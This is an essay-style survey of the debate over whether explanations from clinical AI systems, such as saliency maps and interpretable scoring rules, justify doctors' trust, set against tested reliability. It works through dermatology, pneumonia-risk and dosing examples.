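# Does explainability justify trust in medical AI?

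## Clinical AI, explanations and trust: the basic ideas

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help diagnose disease, predict how a patient's condition will change or choose a treatment. Many of these systems give answers without reasons that a doctor could check. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have built tools to supply those reasons. Supporters hope the tools will let clinicians trust AI with good reason. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether the tools can do this.

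Suppose a dermatologist looks at a brown lesion on a patient's back through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for skin, and judges it a harmless mole. An image classifier trained on photographs of lesions with known diagnoses labels it malignant, with a score of 0.81. She asks for an explanation, and the screen shows the photograph with the pixels that counted most towards the score marked in red, in a patch near the lower edge of the lesion. She now has to choose between a biopsy and sending the patient home. If she looks at the patch again, she may find an irregularity she had missed, or she may see nothing unusual. Either way, she still needs to know how much weight the classifier's label deserves, and it is not obvious that the red patch helps her with that.

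### What clinical AI includes

Image classifiers like hers are the most familiar kind. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to June 2026, 76.2% of them in radiology. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to a record 335 in 2025. The list includes successive versions of the same product, and without these repeats it has 1,195 devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI, which the user may not notice. Other countries' registers are shorter. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* found 125 listings in Australia, compared with 1,357 on the American list at the time.

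An authorisation permits a company to sell a device, but it is weak evidence that patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every device cleared by early December 2025 and found three with an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

Risk scores, another kind of clinical AI, turn a patient's records or vital signs into a number, such as the chance of sepsis in the next few hours. Language models, which produce text in reply to a question, have spread fastest. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of the 270 million queries. In the American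 Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of responding US physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice, mostly for reading and paperwork. 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

Some clinical AI systems advise doctors and others make decisions themselves, and dermatology has both kinds. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that assesses treatments for England's National Health Service (NHS), describes Moleanalyzer pro, which gives doctors extra information when they are deciding about a biopsy. It also covers DERM, which can act without a doctor only when it labels a lesion benign. The patient then leaves the urgent cancer pathway with the result and some safety advice. If DERM labels the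 lesion cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a finer scale for devices that use generative AI. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, lists its four levels: information that does not direct the user, information that directs the user to an action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Products are already becoming more autonomous. UpDoc (2026), a Californian company, announced in June that the FDA had cleared its system, which uses language models to interact directly with patients and adjusts insulin doses within limits that a physician has approved. It is unclear how this fits with MedTech Dive's report, published after the FDA's August paper, that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

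Whether an AI makes decisions alone is a separate question from whether anyone can follow how it works. A model may only give advice even if nobody can follow it, and a rule simple enough for everyone to understand may be used to discharge patients automatically. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found many arguments for explanations in which these questions are confused and any use of unexplainable AI is treated as if the AI made the decision alone.

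### Black boxes and explanations

The dermatologist cannot work out the reasons for the label by looking inside the classifier. It contains millions of parameters, numbers that are adjusted during training, and no single one means anything to her. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) uses the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to these particular parameters. Tiny changes in the data, even in the order of the images, can lead to a different model. Inference opacity, the kind that troubles a clinician with a patient in front of her, means that experts cannot say why this input gives this output.

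A black-box model, or opaque model, is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow in a useful way, even with full access to it. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a complete description of a large neural network's workings is available in principle, but is far too long and tangled for a person to understand. A simple formula that a company keeps secret is not a black box in this sense, because people could follow it if the company published it.

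Opacity may leave the dermatologist with three difficulties, which Hatherley and colleagues take from the philosopher Maya Krishnan. She may lack justification for accepting the label. She may be unable to tell whether bias or an irrelevant feature of the photograph produced it. And she may have no rational way to settle the disagreement between the label and her judgement. Whether opacity has all these effects is part of the dispute.

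Explainability means providing understandable information about how a model works or why it gave a particular output. Writers also use the terms transparency, intelligibility and interpretability, whose meanings overlap to varying degrees. There are two very different ways to provide this information. One is to build an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow directly. For example, a rule might give two points for an irregular border, two for uneven colour and one for a diameter above seven millimetres, and advise referral at three points. The dermatologist could redo the sum herself. The other is to keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output after the fact, such as the red patch in the dermatologist's photograph.

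The scoring rule is its own explanation, but a post hoc explanation is separate from the model and may describe it inaccurately. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. An explanation can be clear and medically sensible but still unfaithful.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the label given to one lesion, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Hatherley and colleagues give the partial dependence plot as an example of a global explanation. It is a curve that shows how predictions across a dataset change as one input, such as the patient's age, increases or decreases. A hospital choosing a system may well want a global explanation, while a doctor who doubts one result will usually ask for a local one.

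What the doctor sees depends on the method. A saliency map, or heat map, colours the regions of an image that most influenced the output. A feature-attribution chart uses a bar for each input to show how it affected the output. It might show that a patient's fast pulse raised a sepsis score and a normal temperature lowered it. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, can produce such charts. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have altered the result. For instance, the model would have labelled the lesion "benign" if its border had been even. Some systems show past cases that the model places close to the current one, perhaps half a dozen lesions with their biopsy results. A language model can write out its reasoning in sentences, which may read much like a colleague's note.

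The saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not what made them important, so the dermatologist cannot tell whether the colour, the border or a stray hair drove the score. Written reasoning can name a feature, but it comes from the same model as the answer, and its fluency is not evidence that the stated reasons produced the answer.

### How to measure whether a system is right

Reliability is how often a system gives correct outputs for a stated task, population and setting. Missing a cancer and alarming a healthy patient are very different mistakes, but a single accuracy figure combines them. Researchers therefore report both sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears.

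In one real-world study that NICE reviewed, DERM, working automatically, had a sensitivity of 94.0% for cancer and a specificity of 73.3%. Teledermatology, in which specialists judge images remotely, had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 71.9%. The study did not test whether the two were equivalent, and the margins of error overlapped.

NICE estimates that about 6% of urgent skin referrals prove to be cancer, so 1,000 referred lesions would include about 60 cancers. At DERM's figures, the system would flag about 56 of the cancers and miss 4. It would also flag about 251 of the 940 other lesions and clear 689. Of the 307 flags, 56 would be right, which is fewer than one in five. Before looking at any heat map, a dermatologist who disagrees with a flag in this population is therefore probably right, while one who disagrees with an "all clear" is very probably wrong.

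The definition of reliability includes "population and setting" because a system's performance can change with either. In another study that NICE considered, DERM's specificity was only 45.0%, against 77.4% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person. Any claim about DERM's reliability therefore applies only to certain lesions in a certain service.

A model that gives probabilities is well calibrated if they match the observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of lesions with a score near 0.8 should turn out to be malignant. A classifier can be good at ranking lesions from least to most suspicious and still be badly calibrated. If only 30% of lesions that score around 0.81 are malignant, the dermatologist's patient is at much lower risk than an 81% chance of malignancy.

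### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about the system. A dermatologist whose hospital requires a biopsy for every flagged lesion relies on the classifier even if she thinks it is worthless. She also trusts the classifier if she relies on it with less checking because she believes it is trustworthy. Monitoring is anything a user does to check outputs before or after acting on them, such as taking a second look through the dermatoscope, asking for a colleague's opinion, or auditing missed cancers every year.

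Trustworthiness is the property of a system that makes trust in it appropriate, whether or not anyone trusts it. Doctors can distrust an excellent system and trust a bad one.

Not everyone defines these terms this way. Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, connect trust with vulnerability and uncertainty, and hold that a clinician's trust in AI concerns consistent results, not motives. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, draw on an account in which reliance comes from past performance, whereas trust is directed at an agent and involves knowingly accepting a risk. On that account, it is doubtful that a classifier is the right sort of thing to trust.

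Hospitals should want appropriate reliance from their doctors, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Some doctors fall short through automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of looking for evidence themselves. Others override too often. According to NICE, second readers at two NHS trusts overturned DERM's decision in 40% to 50% of the cases it had marked for discharge. DERM's sensitivity in that study was between 96% and 100%, so probably very few of these overrides caught a cancer. The readers may have had other good reasons for them, since a lesion can need treatment without being malignant.

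### Causing trust and justifying it

"Explanations build trust" can be a psychological claim, that people trust a system more after seeing its explanations. It can also be a claim in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, that explanations give people a good reason to trust the system. DARPA, the US defence research agency, described the aim of explainable AI as helping users to "appropriately trust" these systems. Trust is appropriate only if there is good reason for it, so a questionnaire about how much users trust a system cannot show that the aim has been met.

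The psychological evidence on whether explanations raise trust is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite one study in which explanations did not raise trust, and another in which "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but contain no information, led to about as much self-reported trust as real ones. The second result is the stronger objection to treating a feeling of trust as evidence that the trust is justified. If uninformative explanations produce as much trust as real ones, the feeling doesn't show that the user has learned anything about the system. Mattioli and Pelillo similarly criticize evaluations that equate trust with user satisfaction, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can produce misplaced confidence.

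Trust can also arise, and may be justified, without any explanation. Sagona and colleagues compare AI with paracetamol, which doctors trust because of trials, regulation and decades of use, although its precise mechanism remains unclear. They also describe emergency physicians who worked with a sepsis warning system. Some said they would be more likely to trust it if they heard about cases in which it had detected sepsis that they had at first missed.

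Suppose that the red patch is a perfectly faithful explanation, showing exactly which pixels drove the malignant label. The dermatologist then knows why the classifier gave the label, but she may still have no reason to think it is true. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post hoc explanations, concede to the critics that explaining an output does not justify accepting it. But they maintain that explanations can be part of the evidence a clinician uses to justify her own decision.

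### Four positions

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus, nor any movement towards one over time. Much of the disagreement is between four positions.

Those who require explanations hold that a clinician may trust a system's output only if she can understand the reasons for it well enough to assess them. Their main opponents hold that tested reliability is enough. The philosopher Juan Durán develops this view as computational reliabilism, according to which evidence that an opaque system's process is reliable justifies belief in its outputs. Other philosophers object to the word "trust" and argue that clinicians can rely on AI, as they rely on a thermometer, but can trust only agents who can make commitments and answer for them. Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi argue that explanations can support other people's trust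 in the clinician and the AI taken together as one source of decisions, but not the clinician's own trust in the AI.

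## The view that clinicians need explanations before they may trust AI

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed explicability as a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside the four established ones: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Blackman and Veerapen treat him as the figurehead of one camp in the debate, and the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy first, as the figurehead of the other.

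Krishnan discusses the problems of justification, anti-discrimination and reconciliation. Each provides an argument for requiring explanations, although she doesn't endorse these arguments. She thinks interpretability is only one possible way to solve the problems, and that people who treat it as the goal overlook other solutions.

### Accepting a conclusion without its grounds

The justification argument has two premises:

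1. A clinician may accept a conclusion about a patient only if she can assess the grounds for it.
2. Nobody can assess the grounds on which a black-box model reaches its conclusions.
3. Therefore, a clinician may not accept a black-box model's conclusions.

Medical practice gives the first premise some support. According to *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026), professional guidance holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI, even when they cannot realistically question its output. A dermatologist would probably struggle to answer for a biopsy if she could say only that the AI's score was 0.81.

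Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, adds that statistical findings never quite fit the individual patient, who may be an outlier. A physician narrows this gap by using background knowledge to judge whether a finding applies to her patient. When an AI gives no reasons for its output, she has nothing to connect with that knowledge. Funer concludes that she can neither interpret the output nor take responsibility for it.

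The weak point is the word "grounds", which is ambiguous. If it means whatever led the model to its output, the second premise is true but the first is too strict, because doctors accept blood test results without following the chemistry inside the analyser. If it means evidence that the output is likely to be correct, the first premise is plausible but the second is false, because a hospital can get such evidence by testing a black box. Blackman and Veerapen think a clinician can appraise how developers built and tested a model much as she would appraise a drug trial, and can compare her patient with the people in the training data. Defenders of computational reliabilism go further and hold that such evidence can replace explanation.

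Even a faithful explanation may give no reason to accept the output, as with the dermatologist's red patch. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine that an AI recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient, Hal. The explanation shows that the AI gave a lot of weight to Hal's liking for badminton. That liking might be a good proxy for something that affects how many years of good-quality life he can expect, or the weight might come from a bias in the training data.

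Supporters of explanations could argue from a weaker premise, that the clinician needs a reason to think the output is right for this patient. The dermatologist can't tell from a sensitivity of 94% whether the lesion in front of her is one of the cancers the classifier misses. I think this is the best version of the argument, but it makes explanations useful only if they can show when the classifier is wrong.

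### Errors that accuracy figures hide

The anti-discrimination argument has three premises:

1. A clinician may trust a system only if she has good reason to think that neither bias nor an irrelevant feature is driving its outputs.
2. A black box can do well in accuracy tests even when one of them is.
3. Only an explanation of how the system works would reveal this.
4. Therefore, a clinician may not trust a black box without an explanation.

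*Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* (2022) gives an example of the second premise. A deep-learning model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays performed very well at first, but it was relying on traces of the X-ray machine, which stood in an intensive care unit and mostly took images of high-risk patients. The model's performance fell sharply when researchers tried it on outside data. This counts against the third premise, since a further accuracy test was enough to expose the problem.

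The most famous case in this debate, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), is harder to answer. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network. A less accurate model consisted of rules that people could read, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

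Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death matched the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Accuracy figures would miss the danger because they measure how well a model predicts outcomes under existing care, and using the model would change that care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Five of these 100 die after intensive care, compared with 99 (11%) of the other 900. A model that gives patients with asthma a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated for them. It will also do well on new patients from the same hospitals, because those with asthma still go to intensive care. But if doctors use the model to decide whom to send home, patients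 with asthma will lose the treatment that kept their risk at 5%, and perhaps 20 in 100 will die. Testing at a second hospital won't reveal the problem if that hospital also sends patients with asthma to intensive care.

The researchers decided against using the neural network. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they had found it only because another model was readable. The network might have contained similar errors that nobody knew about.

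Caruana and colleagues later built a model for the same task that was both readable and accurate. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Here b is a constant, and each f can be a curve of any shape, which doctors can inspect as a graph. The full model also has terms for some pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the score, but doctors could now see this and correct or remove the term.

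They recognized the asthma term as wrong only because they already knew about asthma. An equally misleading term for a less familiar condition might have looked like a discovery.

A tester can also find this kind of error in a black box if they know what to check. They could change "asthma: no" to "asthma: yes" in a patient's record and watch the predicted risk fall. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) describes a similar test behind US anti-discrimination law, which is whether a person would have been treated differently if only a protected attribute, such as race, had been different. For a model with 50 yes-or-no inputs, the tester can check each one, but errors may depend on combinations of inputs, and there are 1,225 pairs alone.

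Images are harder still, because a tester who wanted to change only the patient's race wouldn't know which pixels to alter. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, cite a study in which AI models could detect patients' race from medical images such as X-rays, although trained professionals could not. The models could do this even after the researchers had allowed for obvious clues such as body build and tissue density.

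A clinician could compare outcomes between groups without opening a black box. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, and a review finds that Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The reviewers would still have to find out why, since the White patients might have been sicker.

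So the word "only" in the third premise is too strong. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, make the more defensible claim that explainable algorithms may make biases easier to find and reduce. The asthma case supports this claim, at least for models whose inputs doctors understand.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

A doctor who follows a system only when it agrees with her gains little from it except confidence. The reconciliation argument therefore concerns the cases where trust matters most:

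1. When a clinician disagrees with a system, she may adopt its conclusion only if she has a rational way to tell which of them is wrong.
2. People can find this out by exchanging reasons, but an opaque system has none to offer her.
3. Therefore, she may not adopt an opaque system's conclusion when she disagrees with it.

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, develop the problem using the epistemological idea of peer disagreement, which is disagreement between two people who are equally competent on the question. In their example, a dermatologist classifies a skin lesion one way and an algorithm, with similar confidence, classifies it another way.

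If a colleague disagreed with her, the dermatologist would ask why. The colleague might point out a patch of colour she had overlooked, or the dermatologist might mention something in the patient's history that the colleague hadn't known. Either of them could discover a mistake. The algorithm gives her a label and a score, which she cannot question. Grote and Berens think she can do very little on epistemic grounds to settle the disagreement, and they wonder whether she should wake her superior. Funer calls this a stalemate, because her medical reasons stand against the algorithm's record of accuracy.

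*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) points out that Grote and Berens still call it "a reasonable choice" for her to defer to the algorithm, since several experts' opinions probably went into training and validating it.

It could be rational for a dermatologist to defer to a classifier without an explanation. Suppose the dermatologist diagnoses 90% of lesions correctly and the classifier 95%, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The classifier alone is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and the dermatologist alone in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, so the classifier is right in 9.5 of every 14 disagreements, or 68%. If they tend to make mistakes on the same lesions, they disagree less often, but the classifier is right in a larger share of the disagreements.

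This only partly answers the first premise. The dermatologist knows who is more likely to be wrong, but if she always defers to the AI, she gives up a correct judgement in about a third of their disagreements. An explanation would be valuable if it helped her identify those cases. She must also consider how harmful each mistake would be, since an unnecessary biopsy is usually much less harmful than a missed melanoma.

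The dermatologist could also combine her estimate with the classifier's. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) describes a "peer model" that averages the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities, then argues for alternatives. If the dermatologist thinks there is a 20% chance of malignancy and the classifier's score is 81%, the average is 50.5%. This gives both the same weight, which makes sense only if they are about equally reliable and the score is well calibrated.

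Pozzi and colleagues doubt that doctors and AI systems are peers, because they have different evidence. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding. The doctor might choose a short course of blood thinners instead, without deciding that either side was simply wrong. This is a good answer for treatments, where compromise is possible and the patient's wishes matter. It is less helpful for the dermatologist, because the patient's lesion is either malignant or not.

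Another option is to ask a second doctor whenever the AI disagrees with the first, as Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel recommend. Pozzi and colleagues object that this takes time, which a patient with a blood clot may not have, and that the second doctor may disagree with both the first doctor and the AI.

### Are doctors any more transparent?

Critics also argue that requiring explanations from AI is a double standard. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023) quotes John Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and reasoning and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. An experienced dermatologist may feel that a lesion looks wrong before she can say why. If her colleagues may trust her judgement anyway, it seems unfair to demand more from a classifier with a better record.

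Funer replies that a patient or colleague can ask a doctor to justify her recommendation and check whether the answer is consistent and fits the evidence, which they can't do with an opaque system.

I find this reply convincing, but it changes the demand from a true account of how a judgment was reached to a reason that the clinician can check. Suppose a colleague says that the lesion has an irregular border. The dermatologist can look at the border, and what she sees is evidence even if something else caused the colleague's first impression.

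An AI could give reasons like that and still be a black box. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a "justifiable AI", a second system, based on a language model, that produces plausible justifications for the first system's recommendations. Doctors can also now ask language models follow-up questions, so the contrast Funer drew in 2022 is less sharp.

Lim and colleagues object that such a system would be like a brilliant speaker whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions, good or bad. The speaker's arguments would be poor evidence that a decision was right, because he would argue just as well for a wrong one. Lim and colleagues also say that language models such as GPT-4 reason badly. That criticism is now out of date, but their first objection becomes more worrying as models get better at arguing.

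The same objection applies to doctors who rationalise their decisions, though perhaps less strongly. A colleague who can't find a good reason for her opinion will sometimes withdraw it, whereas a system designed to justify every output never will. The double-standard objection therefore succeeds against anyone who demands a full account of what caused an output, since no doctor could give one for her own judgements. It is weaker against a demand for testable reasons that would be missing if the output were wrong.

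### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks hospitals should avoid these problems by not using black boxes. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she criticises researchers for explaining black boxes when they could be building interpretable models, and argues that post hoc explanations must be partly false. With an interpretable model, the dermatologist can see where her assessment differs from the model's. For example, if a scoring rule has added two points for an irregular border and she can see that the border is even, she has found the mistake.

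Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, calling it a myth that there is "necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard set out her reasons. Much medical data consists of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, and simple models can perform about as well as deep neural networks on such data if it is properly prepared. Building a model also takes several rounds, and researchers who understand the first version can find and fix faults in the data, which may improve accuracy more than a complex algorithm would.

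Rudin would therefore ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless someone shows that no interpretable model can match them. She and Joanna Radin suggest that it may always be possible to build an interpretable model that performs as well, and that researchers haven't been trying.

Her case is strongest for risk scores like the pneumonia model, because doctors can interpret inputs such as blood pressure but not single pixels. For images, Rudin and Radin cite recognition networks that researchers have made more interpretable without losing much accuracy. One design compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities. A dermatologist could see which patches the network had matched but might not know whether it had matched them for colour, texture or something else.

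Explanation is harder still for text, because a large language model has no short list of features whose contributions a doctor could add up. Rudin's advice is therefore little help to a doctor who types a clinical question into a language model, unless the advice is to use a different tool. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, expects explanation to become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models grow. He thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, because models can be useful even when the explanations are incorrect.

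Interpretable models may sometimes be less accurate than opaque ones. *Stop comparing spells* (2026), which defends interpretable methods, describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and has a sensitivity of 75%. The other combines hundreds of variables and has a sensitivity of 85%. For every 1,000 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, the second model would warn doctors about 100 more. If it raises no more false alarms than the first, that is a strong reason to use it. The article first argues that such gaps often reflect too little investment in interpretable models. That is a reason to invest more, but it doesn't settle which model a hospital should use while the gap remains.

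London has called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a simpler model may be better for patients even if it is less accurate, because accuracy helps patients only if doctors respond well to the output. People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them. Experts and people who find the algorithm opaque are especially prone to this.

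Suppose doctors working alone would miss 100 cancers. A black box flags 60 of them and an interpretable model flags 50. If doctors act on half of the black box's correct flags and 80% of the interpretable model's, they catch 30 of these cancers with the black box and 40 with the interpretable model. If they act on the same share of correct flags from each, they catch more with the black box.

The argument depends on numbers like these, but Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard offer no trial in which patients did better with the less accurate model. They claim only that this could happen in some cases, and they accept that black boxes could bring substantial benefits. Their point about uptake also concerns what causes trust, so it doesn't show that a doctor who trusts a well-tested black box is making a mistake. They note that designers would have a reason to build interpretable models even if doctors'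 preference for them were a prejudice.

### Learning from the system's reasons

Lim and colleagues defend transparency without claiming that it is necessary. They agree that testing can establish whether a black box is reliable and fair. But they think transparency also allows critical engagement, in which doctors assess a system's reasons, compare them with their own, and decide whether to change their minds. Only interpretable models and highly faithful explanations count as transparent for this purpose.

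In one of their examples, a doctor plans one treatment and an AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a disease, which she had overlooked, and changes her plan. She could have reached the same decision by deferring to a black box, but she wouldn't have learned anything she could use with her next patient.

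With a black box, she would have to choose between keeping to her own plan, knowing that the system is usually more accurate, and acting against her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think that the second option threatens her integrity. This seems a real concern, but a patient might reasonably care more about getting the right treatment.

Transparency can also help when the system's prediction matches the clinician's judgment. Lim and colleagues imagine a nurse who suspects that a patient with breathing difficulties is going into cardiac arrest, but can't say why. The AI makes the same prediction and identifies a breathing pattern, which the nurse can look for in future. They also cite research in which an AI model linked creatinine, which doctors measure to check the kidneys, to outcomes in some cardiac arrest patients. Researchers then included creatinine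 in a new score for deciding who should receive a form of life support.

Lim and colleagues say even Hal's badminton might be informative. It could indicate that he is active, and his doctor could use it to start a conversation about what he wants from his care. They expect a proven model's reasoning to be worth studying because it leads to accurate predictions.

The asthma case shows how this can go wrong. The rule about asthma was easy to understand, faithfully reported and helpful for predicting deaths in the records. A young doctor who learned from it would have concluded that asthma protects people with pneumonia. Lim and colleagues do say that researchers should investigate why creatinine is linked to outcomes. Such work can take years, and they concede that in an emergency even stopping to think about the system's reasons may delay the patient's care too long.

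## The view that tested reliability is enough

Doctors also use treatments without knowing how they work when there is no urgency. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century although nobody is sure why it helps. Alex John London based his 2019 argument against requiring explanations from AI on examples like these.

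### Medicine without mechanisms

London thinks that explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer and died more often than the control group.

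London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, evidence that something works is worth more than an explanation of how it works. He wants regulators to treat AI as they treat drugs, by stating the tasks for which tests have shown a system to be accurate and discouraging other uses.

*Justifiability and AI* restates the argument using paracetamol, as Sagona and colleagues do, and stresses the role of institutions in trust. If the public believed that the FDA did not care about patients' safety, its approval of a drug would reassure nobody.

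The article also argues that understanding isn't sufficient for trust. Its example is a simple, transparent algorithm that manages a queue for donated organs fairly, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less. That is true, but the example also gives a reason to want transparency, since a patient who couldn't see inside the algorithm might never discover the rule about cars.

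The comparison with drugs has limits, but it helps answer one objection. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* (Prince and Savulescu, 2025) discusses Hendrik Kempt and colleagues' objection that a doctor may be unable to explain how a new machine works, but a technician or developer can, whereas nobody can explain how a black box works. Paracetamol is a good answer, because nobody can fully explain how it works either.

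A more serious difference is that a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while most tests of AI measure only whether its labels match the correct diagnoses. Lunde found evaluations of patient outcomes for just three of 1,357 authorised devices. The analogy therefore supports trust in AI that has evidence as good as a drug's, which few products have.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people generally adopt this theory about machine learning without saying so. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a version for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

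Defenders of this view argue that neural networks are opaque. If someone stopped a network in the middle of a calculation, nobody could work out what it had done so far or what it would do next, because human memory is too small and human reasoning too slow. A second program that explains the first, perhaps by drawing a heat map, does not solve the problem, they say, because it is opaque too. A dermatologist would still need a reason to believe that the red patch on the map shows how the classifier works. If that reason came from a third program, she would need a reason to believe that program as well.

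This argument doesn't apply to interpretable models, since a scoring rule needs no second program to explain it. But such models aren't always available. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026) note in *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?* that they may be impossible for generative AI. The argument is also in tension with reliabilism. If tests can justify belief in an opaque classifier's outputs, they should also be able to justify belief in an opaque explainer's outputs.

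Durán and Jongsma's own solution is to leave the black box closed. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. The formal definition, which they take from Durán and Formanek, compares two probabilities:

P(next results correct | reliable process) > P(next results correct | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

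Suppose two systems have each recommended ten correct doses, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. The reliable one is more likely to get the eleventh right, but a hospital can't tell from the ten doses alone which system it has bought.

Hospitals therefore need other evidence, and Durán and Formanek list four indicators of reliability. The first is verification and validation, which means comparing a system's answers with known solutions (verification) and with experimental data (validation). The second, robustness analysis, tests whether a result reflects the core features of a model or an accident of how someone built it. It would be a bad sign if a trivial change to dose-AI's assumptions doubled a patient's dose. The other two indicators are the system's history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

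Durán and Jongsma put most weight on experts, partly because reliability varies between institutions. They note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

Several commentators in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* doubted that these indicators could replace transparency. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reply that the indicators support different degrees of trust, and that they never meant the list to be complete or ranked. This makes the theory flexible, but hard to apply when indicators conflict. If a hospital finds that dose-AI did well in validation but badly at two other hospitals, the theory provides no way to decide which result should count for more.

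Durán and Jongsma are also unclear about the role of transparency. They write that more of it is "not always necessary", but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) write that "confusion results". They think the first statement fits reliabilism better, at least where reliability belongs to the AI alone and not to the AI and its user together. Durán and Jongsma's reply to the commentators supports this reading, because they say their theory doesn't require anyone to look inside the algorithm. Transparency is then one more possible indicator of reliability, useful when a hospital can get it.

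### Tested and untested reliability

A theory of justification is externalist if facts that a person knows nothing about can justify her belief. Standard reliabilism is externalist, since it requires only that a reliable process produced the belief. Durán calls computational reliabilism an externalist epistemology of algorithms.

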